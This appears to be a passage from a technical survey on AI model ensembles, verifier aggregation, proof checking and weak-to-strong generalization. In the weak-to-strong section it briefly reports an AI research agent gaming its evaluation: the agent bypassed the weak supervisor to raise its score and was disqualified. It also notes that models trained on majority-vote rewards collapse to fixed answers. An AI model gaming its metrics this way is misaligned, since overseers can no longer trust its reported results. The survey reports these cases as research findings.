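A selector can use each model's past accuracy to decide which to trust, but it can also compare the candidate answers themselves. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) tested this on ten open models, a small and a larger one from each of five families. The tasks were repairing faulty Java code (HumanEval-Java and Defects4J) and writing Python programs (LiveCodeBench).

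Each model wrote ten programs per problem. A selector then kept ten programs from the whole pool, and a problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the benchmark's tests. This resembles the situation of a developer with time to try ten programs. The selector only has to include one working program among the ten, because running the tests shows which programs work.

The consensus method scores each program by its total similarity to the others and keeps the ten with the highest scores. The diversity method starts with the highest- and lowest-scoring programs, then repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. "Equal shares" takes the first one or two programs from each model. The table gives the number of problems solved when similarity is measured by CodeBLEU, which compares the text and structure of programs.

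| Benchmark and models | Best model | Consensus | Equal shares | Diversity | Coverage | Gap closed by diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Java, five small | 110 | 64 | 112 | 128 | 132 | 82% |
| HumanEval-Java, five larger | 122 | 82 | 127 | 131 | 139 | 53% |
| HumanEval-Java, all ten | 122 | 69 | 123 | 127 | 141 | 26% |
| Defects4J, five small | 89 | 22 | 88 | 135 | 153 | 72% |
| Defects4J, five larger | 112 | 35 | 116 | 162 | 181 | 72% |
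| Defects4J, all ten | 112 | 25 | 97 | 164 | 205 | 56% |
| LiveCodeBench, five small | 130 | 102 | 142 | 141 | 154 | 46% |
| LiveCodeBench, five larger | 155 | 103 | 168 | 170 | 177 | 68% |
| LiveCodeBench, all ten | 155 | 103 | 169 | 160 | 185 | 17% |

Consensus did worse than the best model in all nine cases. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues attribute this to a *popularity trap*, in which models often write similar programs with the same fault. Suppose 30 of 50 programs are variants of one wrong solution and two are right. Selecting by consensus fills all ten places with the wrong variants, while selecting for diversity uses one or two places on them and leaves the rest for other ideas.

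Consensus would be a poor way to fill a shortlist even if the popular program were usually right, because nine near-copies of it add almost nothing to the first. So the results don't show that a plurality vote for a single program would fail as badly. They also don't show that diversity can pick a single program, since the method relies on tests to find the working one among ten. A program can also pass the tests and still be incorrect.

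The paper reports that diversity-based selection achieved over 95% of the small ensemble's potential on HumanEval-Java. It solved 128 of the 132 solvable problems (97%), but the best small model alone solved 83% of them.

The diversity method did worst on LiveCodeBench with all ten models. It solved nine fewer problems than equal shares, and four of the five measures tried with it did worse than equal shares. Adding the five small models to the five larger ones raised coverage from 177 to 185 but lowered the number solved from 170 to 160. This is probably because each model's first program is its best guess, and a search for unusual programs skips some of these guesses in favor of programs that are unusual because they are broken.

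Equal shares had the opposite problem on Defects4J, where weak models took up half the places and the ten-model shortlist solved 15 fewer bugs than the best model alone. With two models, equal shares did worse than the better model in 17 of 45 pairs on that benchmark. Selecting for diversity beat the better model in every pair on all three benchmarks.

### Selectors that run tests

A selector that has to return one program can write its own tests to compare the candidates. Ehrlich and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, they combined their own system's fix with one from each of the four systems then leading the public ranking. The selector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the problem and the five fixes, wrote a test meant to tell them apart, and received the results of running it on each fix. It could then choose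 a fix or write another test.

The selected fixes solved 331 problems, compared with 314 for the best system and 404 for an oracle selector. The comparison with the best system is fairly strict, because the researchers identified that system on the same problems. But OpenAI had already reported 71.7% for a single model, o3, which is 5.5 points more than the selected fixes.

The same method closed about half of the gap when it chose among ten fixes from the researchers' own system, after first narrowing them to the three that passed the most of the system's own tests. Without this filter or the chance to write new tests, a model that read all ten fixes and picked one did worse than simply counting passed tests, since running the programs provided information that reading them didn't.

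Ten attempts by one system probably also include more obvious failures than the five systems' answers. Each of the five had submitted its final choice, so the selector had to find subtler faults. This would explain why the selector closed less of the gap for the ensemble, even though the ensemble's coverage was 11 points higher.

### Combining many weak verifiers

Answers to most questions can't be checked by running a program, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined the judgments of reward models and model judges, which they call verifiers. Their method, Weaver, estimates each verifier's accuracy from very few correct labels and the pattern of agreement between verifiers.

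Weaver first turns each verifier's scores into verdicts of accept or reject. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are correct, and let $\tau_i$ and $f_i$ be the true and false acceptance rates of verifier $i$. Assume that two verifiers' verdicts are independent once it is fixed whether the candidate is correct. The covariance of their verdicts is then

$$c_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)(\tau_i - f_i)(\tau_j - f_j).$$

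Accurate verifiers agree because they respond to the same fact, so their agreement reveals their accuracy. With three verifiers, the three covariances are enough to solve for each one:

$$(\tau_1 - f_1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{\pi(1-\pi)\,c_{23}}.$$

If half the candidates are correct and the covariances between verifiers' verdicts are $c_{12}=0.06$, $c_{13}=0.03$ and $c_{23}=0.02$, the three verifiers accept correct candidates at rates 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 higher than incorrect ones. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate then determines both of its rates. Weaver fits equations of this kind for all its verifiers at once and picks the candidate most likely to be correct given their verdicts.

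Shared errors undermine the method because they also produce agreement. If verifiers 1 and 2 make some of the same mistakes, raising $c_{12}$ to 0.10, the estimates change to 0.77, 0.52 and 0.15, although no verifier's accuracy has changed. Verifiers 1 and 2 now appear more accurate than they are, and verifier 3, which doesn't share their mistakes, appears less accurate.

The weights still made a large difference in practice. Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 candidate answers per question, and accuracy is the average over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

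| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote of the 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model alone | 72.7% |
| Weaver, 33 verifiers | 87.7% |
| Oracle selector | 91.9% |

Weighting judges by accuracy made almost no difference in Kohli's panel of nine strong judges. Weaver's verifiers varied far more, with accuracies up to 37.5 points apart, so weighting them equally gave poor verifiers too much influence. Without discarding any verifiers, Weaver's average score fell to 79.4%. No single rule for discarding verifiers exceeded 85.2% across the four tests, so part of the headline result depends on adapting the rule to each test.

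Coverage also overstates the quality of some candidate pools because it counts lucky guesses. On GPQA, whose questions have four options, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right 28% of the time, little better than guessing. Yet its 100 answers per question included the correct option on 95% of questions. When most correct candidates are lucky guesses, the selector has to work out the answer itself. The smaller version of Weaver chose correctly on 47% of questions.

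A method that beats a single answer from the generating model also doesn't necessarily beat the best model available. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.7% on the same tests with one answer per question, one point below Weaver, which used 100 answers and 33 verifiers.

### Mixing models or resampling the best one

A developer who has the budget for six answers could get them from six models or from six runs of the best one. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued for using different models. In their method, several models answer, and other models read those answers and write new ones. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares answers with reference answers, while GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%. Coverage doesn't limit the method, because it writes a new answer instead of picking one.

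In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether combining answers helps because they come from different models. They changed only the answers given to the *aggregator*, the model that writes the final answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the best of six models scored 53.1% alone. Combining one answer from each of the six scored 59.1%, and combining six answers from the best model scored 65.7%.

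They then tried 13 mixtures of three small models that specialize in general knowledge (MMLU), code reasoning (CRUX) and mathematics (MATH). The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Answers combined | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best model alone) | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six from the best model | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Six from the best model, which also aggregates | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

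On CRUX and MATH, even the best mixture chosen in hindsight did worse than the best model alone, partly because of the aggregator. In the second and third rows, the aggregator was the general-knowledge model, which scores only 53.8% on MATH by itself. Even when all six answers came from the mathematics model, the aggregated answer was less accurate than the mathematics model alone.

Li and colleagues measured how scores depended on the answers' average accuracy and diversity, across about 70 combinations per test. Both helped, but accuracy mattered more. A one-standard-deviation increase in average accuracy was associated with gains of 2.6 points on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH. The same increase in diversity was associated with gains of 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 points, respectively.

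Mixing helped in a few narrow cases. When questions from all three tests were pooled without labels showing which test they came from, two of the 13 mixtures beat six answers from the model with the best overall average, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Choosing the right specialist for each test scored about three points higher still. In another experiment, the aggregator had already combined 30 answers from one model. Adding answers from an equally accurate model raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding answers from a model 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%.

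Mixing models can also protect against choosing the wrong one to resample. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% and 66.4% on MMLU, too close to say reliably which was better. Combining six answers from Qwen gave 69.0%, and combining six from Llama gave 71.3%. Combining three from each gave 70.7%, closer to Llama's result than to Qwen's.

### Checking parts of an answer

Researchers later looked for selectors that can handle answers no single test can verify. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) split candidate answers into individual claims, such as whether a scan shows a particular organ, and checked only the claims that could change the choice. One check can support some candidates and contradict others. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six reliable claim checks identify the right candidate. Checking whole candidates one by one would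 take 60 checks to pick the right one more than 95% of the time. Checking a claim doesn't help with the choice if all the leading candidates agree on it.

The experiments used four sets of medical image questions, with 16 candidate answers per question from one model. Coverage ranged from 61.5% to 82.1%. The checks improved selection only in some cases, depending on how reliable they were and whether any candidate was correct. The checking model was nearly eight times as large as the one that wrote the candidates, so a developer should also compare the result with the larger model's own answers.

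An approach that needs less computation is to ask each model how confident it is in its own answer. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) studies this for ensembles of different models that read both images and text. It compares each ensemble with whichever member did best for each combination of dataset, prompt and random seed. This standard is stricter than the one a developer faces in practice, because nobody could know in advance which member would do best each time.

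### Proof checkers

Formal mathematics comes closest to having an oracle selector. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions, so its false acceptance rate is zero, barring faults in the checker. In Iyengar's formula, the limit on success is then 100% for any theorem a model has some chance of proving.

Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof, independently of the others. With a perfect checker, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of yielding at least one valid proof, and 10,000 attempts almost certainly yield one. A judge that accepted every valid proof and 1% of invalid ones would be a poor substitute, because only 9% of the proofs it accepted would be valid.

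Many copies of one model can therefore be enough. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A system running a single unreleased Anthropic model found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, in the theory of quantum computing. It did so on the third day of its run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). Agents in such systems can build on one another's work, so their attempts aren't independent like those in the calculation, but the checker still rejects every invalid result.

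Mixing models can waste attempts when the best model is known. If only one of ten models can prove the theorem, splitting 10,000 attempts equally gives that model 1,000 and lowers the chance of success from nearly 100% to 63%. But if nobody knows which model can do it, splitting the attempts is much better than giving them all to one model chosen at random, which succeeds only 10% of the time.

Few tasks allow this kind of selection. Saad-Falcon and Juravsky note in *Beyond Strict Verification* that formal tools provide oracle-level checking only in narrow domains such as mathematical proof. Even there, Lean can't process every proof, because someone first has to express the problem in Lean's language.

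Passing a proof checker also doesn't show that the formal statement is the one people meant. OpenAI's theorem is that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. The same claim without an outside force is a different theorem, and Lean would accept a valid proof of either. If a translation into Lean accidentally made a theorem easier, 10,000 agents would probably prove the easier version, and their valid proof would pass the checker. People still have to read the definitions and the final statement, although they no longer have to check every step of the proof.

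## Training a model on combined or selected outputs

Another model can learn from the labels that a vote or a selector produces. This student sometimes becomes more accurate than any of its teachers because it can filter out random mistakes in the labels.

### An implicit vote

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with chess. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, written out as text. The models were given no board, rules or information about the players' strength. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of about 1500, above every player they had learned from.

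They did so only at a low *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable output. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the rest divide evenly among six worse moves. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most probable move, which here is the best one. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as a plurality vote among the players.

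Zhang and colleagues prove that when all teachers label the same kinds of input equally often, an imitator needs a low temperature to beat the best teacher. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator scores exactly the average of its teachers' scores, so it can't beat the best one. They also prove that a single teacher can be enough. If a player chooses the best move 60% of the time and a random move otherwise, a low-temperature imitator always chooses the best move, because it in effect takes a vote among the player's choices on different occasions.

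The 1500 model did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in its training data. Voting removes a mistake only if most players don't make it. If 60% of players make the same mistake, the model will make it every time at a low temperature.

### Removing noise, choosing experts and combining knowledge

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways in which a student can surpass all its teachers. They tested all three using facts about invented people and places, which a pretrained model can't already know. Simulated experts, each making its own errors, wrote short texts about these facts, and GPT-2, a small language model, learned from the texts.

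The chess case is an example of removing noise. When each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a student model trained on 100 experts' answers got more than 80% of questions right at a temperature of 0, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1. Most experts are wrong about most facts, but their wrong answers are scattered over many alternatives, so the correct answer can still get the most votes.

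Choosing experts works even when nonexperts share a misconception, provided that people write mostly about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be their accuracies on input $x$, and $g_a(x)$ and $g_b(x)$ the shares of the training texts on $x$ that each wrote. At a temperature of 1, the student's accuracy on $x$ is

$$g_ar_a + g_br_b = \frac{r_a+r_b}{2} + \frac{(g_a-g_b)(r_a-r_b)}{2}.$$

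Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each averages 60% on questions divided equally between the fields. If each writes 80% of the texts in their own field, a student model trained on those texts scores 0.6 + (0.6 × 0.6)/2 = 78% without any voting. The product in parentheses multiplies the gap between the experts' accuracies in a field by the gap between their shares of its texts. If both write equally about everything, the student scores 60%, and if they write mostly about each other's field, it does worse than either expert. Abreu and colleagues prove that the average of this product must be positive for the student to beat both experts. When one expert is better overall, the gain must also exceed that expert's lead over the average of the two.

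A student can also combine knowledge that is spread across several teachers. One teacher may have learned only which town a person was born in, and another only which country that town is in, so neither can give the person's country of birth. A student that has learned both facts may be able to. Abreu and colleagues argue that this happens when combining facts is a simpler solution than memorizing every answer separately. Coverage limits the other two ways but not this one, because the student can answer questions that every teacher gets wrong.

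### Weak-to-strong generalization

In these experiments the student starts with little relevant knowledge. But a large pretrained model may already know more than its supervisor, in which case the supervisor's labels mainly show it what the task is. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model as the supervisor to represent people who must one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

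The test has three steps. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and train a larger model on those weak labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels for comparison. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{clean-label accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

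A value of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels were as useful as correct ones.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used a chat model of 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a base model of 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a value of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days running experiments and sharing their findings, and reached 0.97, nearly closing the gap. Their work cost about $18,000.

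The agents could submit each idea to a server that returned its PGR, so they reached their best score by optimizing against the measure itself. Results on other tasks are a fairer guide. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at coding. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. That trial tested one idea with a simple scoring method, so the approach could still work at larger scale, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

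### Several weak supervisors or one

PGR compares a student with its own supervisor and with the same model trained on clean labels. It doesn't show whether training on several supervisors' outputs is better than training on the best supervisor's alone. Some experiments test this more directly than others.

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) builds an ensemble by *boosting*, in which each new member's training focuses on the examples that earlier members got wrong. It applies boosting to individual tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Up to five members then write each answer together, and the more accurate members' probabilities count for more. The members were trained on one half of a dataset and then labeled the other half. The student learned from the correct labels in the first half and the members' weak labels in the second. The table gives accuracy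 in percent for members with 3 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion.

| | ARC (science) | QuaRTz (reasoning) | Math-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weak model | 54.0 | 81.3 | 61.7 |
| Ensemble of weak models | 57.0 | 85.2 | 64.0 |
| Student, correct half only | 56.0 | 83.5 | 62.9 |
| Student, plus a single model's labels | 56.7 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| Student, plus the ensemble's labels | 58.7 | 88.1 | 65.0 |
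| Student, correct labels in place of weak ones | 59.4 | 88.8 | 65.9 |

The ensemble's labels made the student two to three points more accurate than a single model's labels did. The single model is a reasonable stand-in for the ensemble's best member, because boosting trains later members to fix its errors rather than to do well alone. Its labels added at most 1.5 points to the accuracy the student reached by learning from the correct half, and nothing on Math-MC. Using the ensemble therefore turned weak labels that added little into labels almost as useful as correct ones.

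Ensembles help less when their members differ only in the random seed used for training. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), two copies of a strong model argued for opposite answers over three turns. Four weak models learned to judge the answers after reading the arguments, and the average of their predictions became the label for the strong student. In some ensembles, all four weak models read the same debate and differed only in their training seed, while in others each read a different debate about the same question. The ensembles with different debates consistently did better, because a new debate can raise arguments that an earlier one missed and a new seed adds no evidence. This fits the earlier finding that copies of one model gain little from voting.

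Accuracy was modestly higher than for a student trained on one weak model's labels without debate, rising from 91.5% to 92.6% on science questions and by 0.6 to 0.7 points on three other tests. These gains combine the effects of debate and averaging. PGR makes them look larger when the gap is narrow. On a test of which chatbot reply people prefer, Lang and colleagues report that PGR doubled from 35% to 70%, but accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 50.2%, about what guessing between two replies would score. Training on correct labels raised it only to 50.8%.

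Weak supervisors can become much less reliable on unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) found that students trained on one weak model's labels did worse than that weak model on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. Supervisors that performed almost equally on familiar data also differed widely on unfamiliar data, which makes a plain average of their outputs risky.

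The RAVEN method learns the supervisors' weights while it trains the student. The student first trains only on examples where all supervisors agree, so that it doesn't favor whichever supervisor resembles its untrained predictions. Training then alternates between adjusting the student to fit the weighted labels and adjusting the weights to fit the student. In most runs, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although the method used no correct labels for the new data.

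| Student's supervision | Wildlife photos | Tumor images | Satellite images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak model | 46.8% | 67.8% | 25.7% | 46.8% |
| Plain average of three | 49.4% | 72.2% | 27.5% | 49.7% |
| Best of three, chosen in hindsight | 53.2% | 73.2% | 28.6% | 51.7% |
| RAVEN, three | 52.8% | 73.7% | 29.5% | 52.0% |

RAVEN clearly beat the plain average but only tied with the best supervisor. Its lead of 0.3 points is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.8 to 3.9 points depending on the dataset. Matching the best supervisor is still useful, because a developer without labels wouldn't know which supervisor was best. All the students scored far below the average of 84% that Jeon and colleagues obtained with correct labels.

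A developer can also discard doubtful labels instead of averaging them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (*Trust Functions*, 2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer was correct from the model's internal activations. They trained the network on a labeled dataset, then used it to select which of the weak model's answers on other datasets to use as training labels. A 13-billion-parameter student averaged 74.7% accuracy on five question-answering tests when trained on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% when trained on the labels the network selected, and 81.2% when trained on correct labels. The weak model itself scored 43.1%.

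Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried keeping only the labels on which two weak models agreed. With this method, the same student scored 76.7%, and the three largest students in another model family did worse than with random choice. An agreement filter keeps every mistake the two models share, but a filter trained on correct labels can learn to recognize some of them.

### Supervisors that differ from the student

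Similarity between supervisor and student also matters, in addition to similarity among supervisors. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of weak supervisors and strong students on 15 language tasks, and measured how similar each pair's answers were before training. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since a student can gain more from a supervisor that is far more accurate than the untrained student. Adjusting for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35. The result is observational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

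The averages over all 180 training runs show where the gains came from:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or correctly trained student is right | 89.2% |

The last row gives the two models' coverage, which exceeds the clean-label bar by 2.9 points. Training on correct labels therefore doesn't set an upper limit on a student's performance if its supervisor has knowledge that the training examples don't provide.

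Goel and colleagues looked at the questions that only the weak supervisor or only the student trained on correct labels got right. The student trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the student trained on correct labels got right, so it was using knowledge of its own. It also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of that 42.2% may be luck. A second student trained on correct labels would also get some of those questions right, because two training runs don't make identical errors.

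### Which errors the student absorbs

Li and Cai work out exactly what a student inherits from its supervisors when the student is a linear model, such as one that keeps its internal features fixed and trains only a final layer. Such a student can represent only some patterns, so it inherits only the label errors that follow those patterns. If it can fit only straight lines, for instance, label errors that tilt the line will change its predictions, but errors that wiggle evenly above and below the line will not.

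Each supervisor's error therefore has a part that the student absorbs and a part that it filters out. The truth may also contain a pattern that the student can't represent, so let $A$ be the squared error that remains even with correct labels. For a least-squares fit with plenty of data,

$$\text{error of the labels} = \text{absorbed} + \text{filtered},$$

$$\text{error of the student} = A + \text{absorbed}.$$

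The student beats its labels when the filtered error is larger than $A$.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, $A$ is 2 and the labels have an average squared error of 5, made up of an error of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. A student that filters out the 4 and absorbs the 1 has an error of 3, which is lower than the labels' error. A student that does the reverse has an error of 6, which is higher than the labels' error, even though the labels are equally accurate in both cases.

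It follows that the weights that give the most accurate labels can be wrong for the student. Take two supervisors whose errors are uncorrelated in both parts:

| | Absorbed error | Filtered error | Error of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Supervisor 2 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |

The weights that minimize the error of the combined labels are proportional to one over each supervisor's label error, so Supervisor 1 gets five sixths of the weight. The student absorbs an error of (5/6)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 0.1 = 0.70. The weights that minimize the student's absorbed error are proportional to one over each supervisor's absorbed error, so Supervisor 2 gets ten elevenths and the absorbed error falls to 0.09. Using Supervisor 2 alone would give 0.10, although its labels have five times the error of Supervisor 1's. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between the absorbed errors under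 the two weightings, nearly eight here, can be arbitrarily large.

### The error that disagreement cannot reveal

A developer who knew the supervisors' errors could calculate the right weights, but without correct labels the developer sees only the supervisors' answers. As with averages, disagreement among the answers doesn't reveal an error that all the supervisors share. If the truth were different by some amount and every supervisor's error changed by the opposite amount, the labels would stay the same.

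Li and Cai construct two such situations. Each training example has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Supervisor 1 gives the label $2u + z + v$, and Supervisor 2 gives $-2u + z - v$. The true label is either $u/2 + v$ or its negative, and no amount of unlabeled data can show which.

Each squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients that remain after subtracting the truth. If the truth is $u/2 + v$, Supervisor 1's error is $1.5u + z$, so its labels have a squared error of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. A student trained on them learns $2u + z$, so its error is $1.5u + z - v$ and its squared error is 4.25.

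| | Truth is $u/2 + v$ | Truth is $-u/2 - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's labels | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of Supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2's labels | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of Supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student, weights 5/8 and 3/8 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Student, equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student, weights 3/8 and 5/8 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Student, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |

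The best weights are reversed between the two columns, so a method that uses only the supervisors' labels can't choose them reliably. Equal weights are the safest choice, and they beat either supervisor alone in both cases. But both supervisors include $z$, which isn't part of the truth. Every mixture whose weights add up to 1 keeps this shared error in full, and it accounts for 1.00 of the resulting student's error.

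The table also shows why a student's improvement over the labels it was trained on is a poor way to choose a supervisor. If the truth is $u/2 + v$, Supervisor 2's student improves on its labels by 3 and Supervisor 1's student is worse than its labels by 1, but Supervisor 1 still produces the better student. PGR has the same weakness, because poor labels leave more room for improvement.

A few correct labels can be enough to choose the weights. Here they are needed to estimate only one number, how the truth changes with $u$. In general, the extra error from choosing the weights imperfectly is at most proportional to one less than the number of supervisors, divided by the number of correct labels, and it doesn't depend on how many features the student has. But because the labels are used only to choose the weights, they don't remove an error that every supervisor shares.

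These results require squared error, a student whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and the same student and training settings for every mixture. Fine-tuning a whole language model generally breaks these conditions, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one constructed ensemble, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when errors were structured and 0.70 when they weren't. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is such a poor guide to a supervisor's value for real language models. The problem of shared error is more general, since relabeling the truth in this way leaves the training data unchanged for any kind of student.

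### Majority answers as rewards

A model can also be trained on the majority vote among its own answers. In *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each unlabeled question and rewarded those that matched the most common one. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. One of Anthropic's research agents found a similar shortcut when it noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. It ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer, and Anthropic disqualified the entry.

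Suppose each round of training with such a reward doubles the odds of the rewarded answer and shrinks the probabilities of all the others in proportion. On one question, the correct answer starts as the most common, at 40%. On another, a wrong answer starts at 40% and the correct one at 30%.

| Rounds of training | Correct, if the most common answer is right | Correct, if the most common answer is wrong |
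|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% |

Training makes the model more likely to give the answer it already gives most often. If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model's accuracy and coverage would both approach the accuracy of the original majority vote. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Iyengar's mathematics problems, accuracy would rise from 27% toward 43%, but coverage would fall from 98% toward 43%, leaving far fewer correct answers for a better selector to find.

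With real questions, training on one affects the answers to others, because a method learned on one can help with the next. Zuo and colleagues found that trained models were more accurate than the original model's majority vote. This effect can also be harmful, because the reward measures only agreement, and a model's answers agree perfectly if it gives the same answer to every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward of this kind at first worked about as well as one based on correct answers. With longer training, accuracy collapsed as models learned to give a fixed answer regardless of the question.

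Votes from other models would prevent that collapse, because those models don't change as the student trains and a fixed answer would rarely match their votes. But language models often make the same mistakes, and a student rewarded for matching their votes would learn those shared mistakes as readily as the correct answers.

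## Combining human and AI judges

Adding a person to a panel of models may help more than adding another model, even a more accurate one, because people and models may find different questions hard. Researchers call it human-AI *complementarity* when people and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

### When a mixed pair has the advantage

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, set a higher bar. They asked when a person and a machine together beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. In their model, each judge gives every possible label a hidden score, which is noisy but higher on average for the correct label. Let $d_H$ and $d_M$ be the strength of the person's and the machine's signal, meaning the correct label's average lead divided by the spread of the noise. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two judges' noise.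 If a rule makes the best possible use of both sets of scores, the strength $r$ of the combined signal is given by

$$r_{HM}^2 = \frac{d_H^2 + d_M^2 - 2\rho_{HM}\,d_H d_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}, \qquad r_{HH}^2 = \frac{2d_H^2}{1+\rho_{HH}}, \qquad r_{MM}^2 = \frac{2d_M^2}{1+\rho_{MM}}.$$

Accuracy always rises with signal strength, so the mixed pair is more accurate than either of the other pairs exactly when $r_{HM}$ is larger than both $r_{HH}$ and $r_{MM}$.

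Beating the better member alone is easier in this model. The first formula can be rewritten as

$$r_{HM}^2 = d_M^2 + \frac{(d_H - \rho_{HM}\,d_M)^2}{1-\rho_{HM}^2},$$

and the added term is never negative. Even a weak partner therefore does no harm if the rule weights the scores perfectly. But a second machine would also add something, and the person has to add more.

To estimate the correlations, Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. To map where a mixed pair outperforms both two people and two machines, they set these three correlations to 0.33, 0.62 and 0.71. With those values, the person's signal must be between 0.72 and 1.27 times as strong as the machine's. On yes-or-no questions,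 a machine with 80% accuracy would need a human partner with an accuracy between about 73% and 86%. Below that range two machines would do better, and above it two people would. If the person's noise were unrelated to the machine's, the range would widen to between 64% and 96%.

A much simpler rule can also work. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) multiplied each judge's vote by the judge's confidence and a fitted weight, then added up the results. The judges were neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models, which are now old, and they had to pick which of two versions of a study's abstract was genuine. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human judgment improved every team of models. When the researchers ignored confidence, mixed teams no longer did reliably better.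 The researchers had avoided the strongest models because people can add little when a model is far more accurate than they are.

### The usual result

In most experiments, a person sees the AI's output and then decides, so the person is both one of the judges and the one who selects between them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, and more than 95% of the human-AI systems in its data worked this way. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

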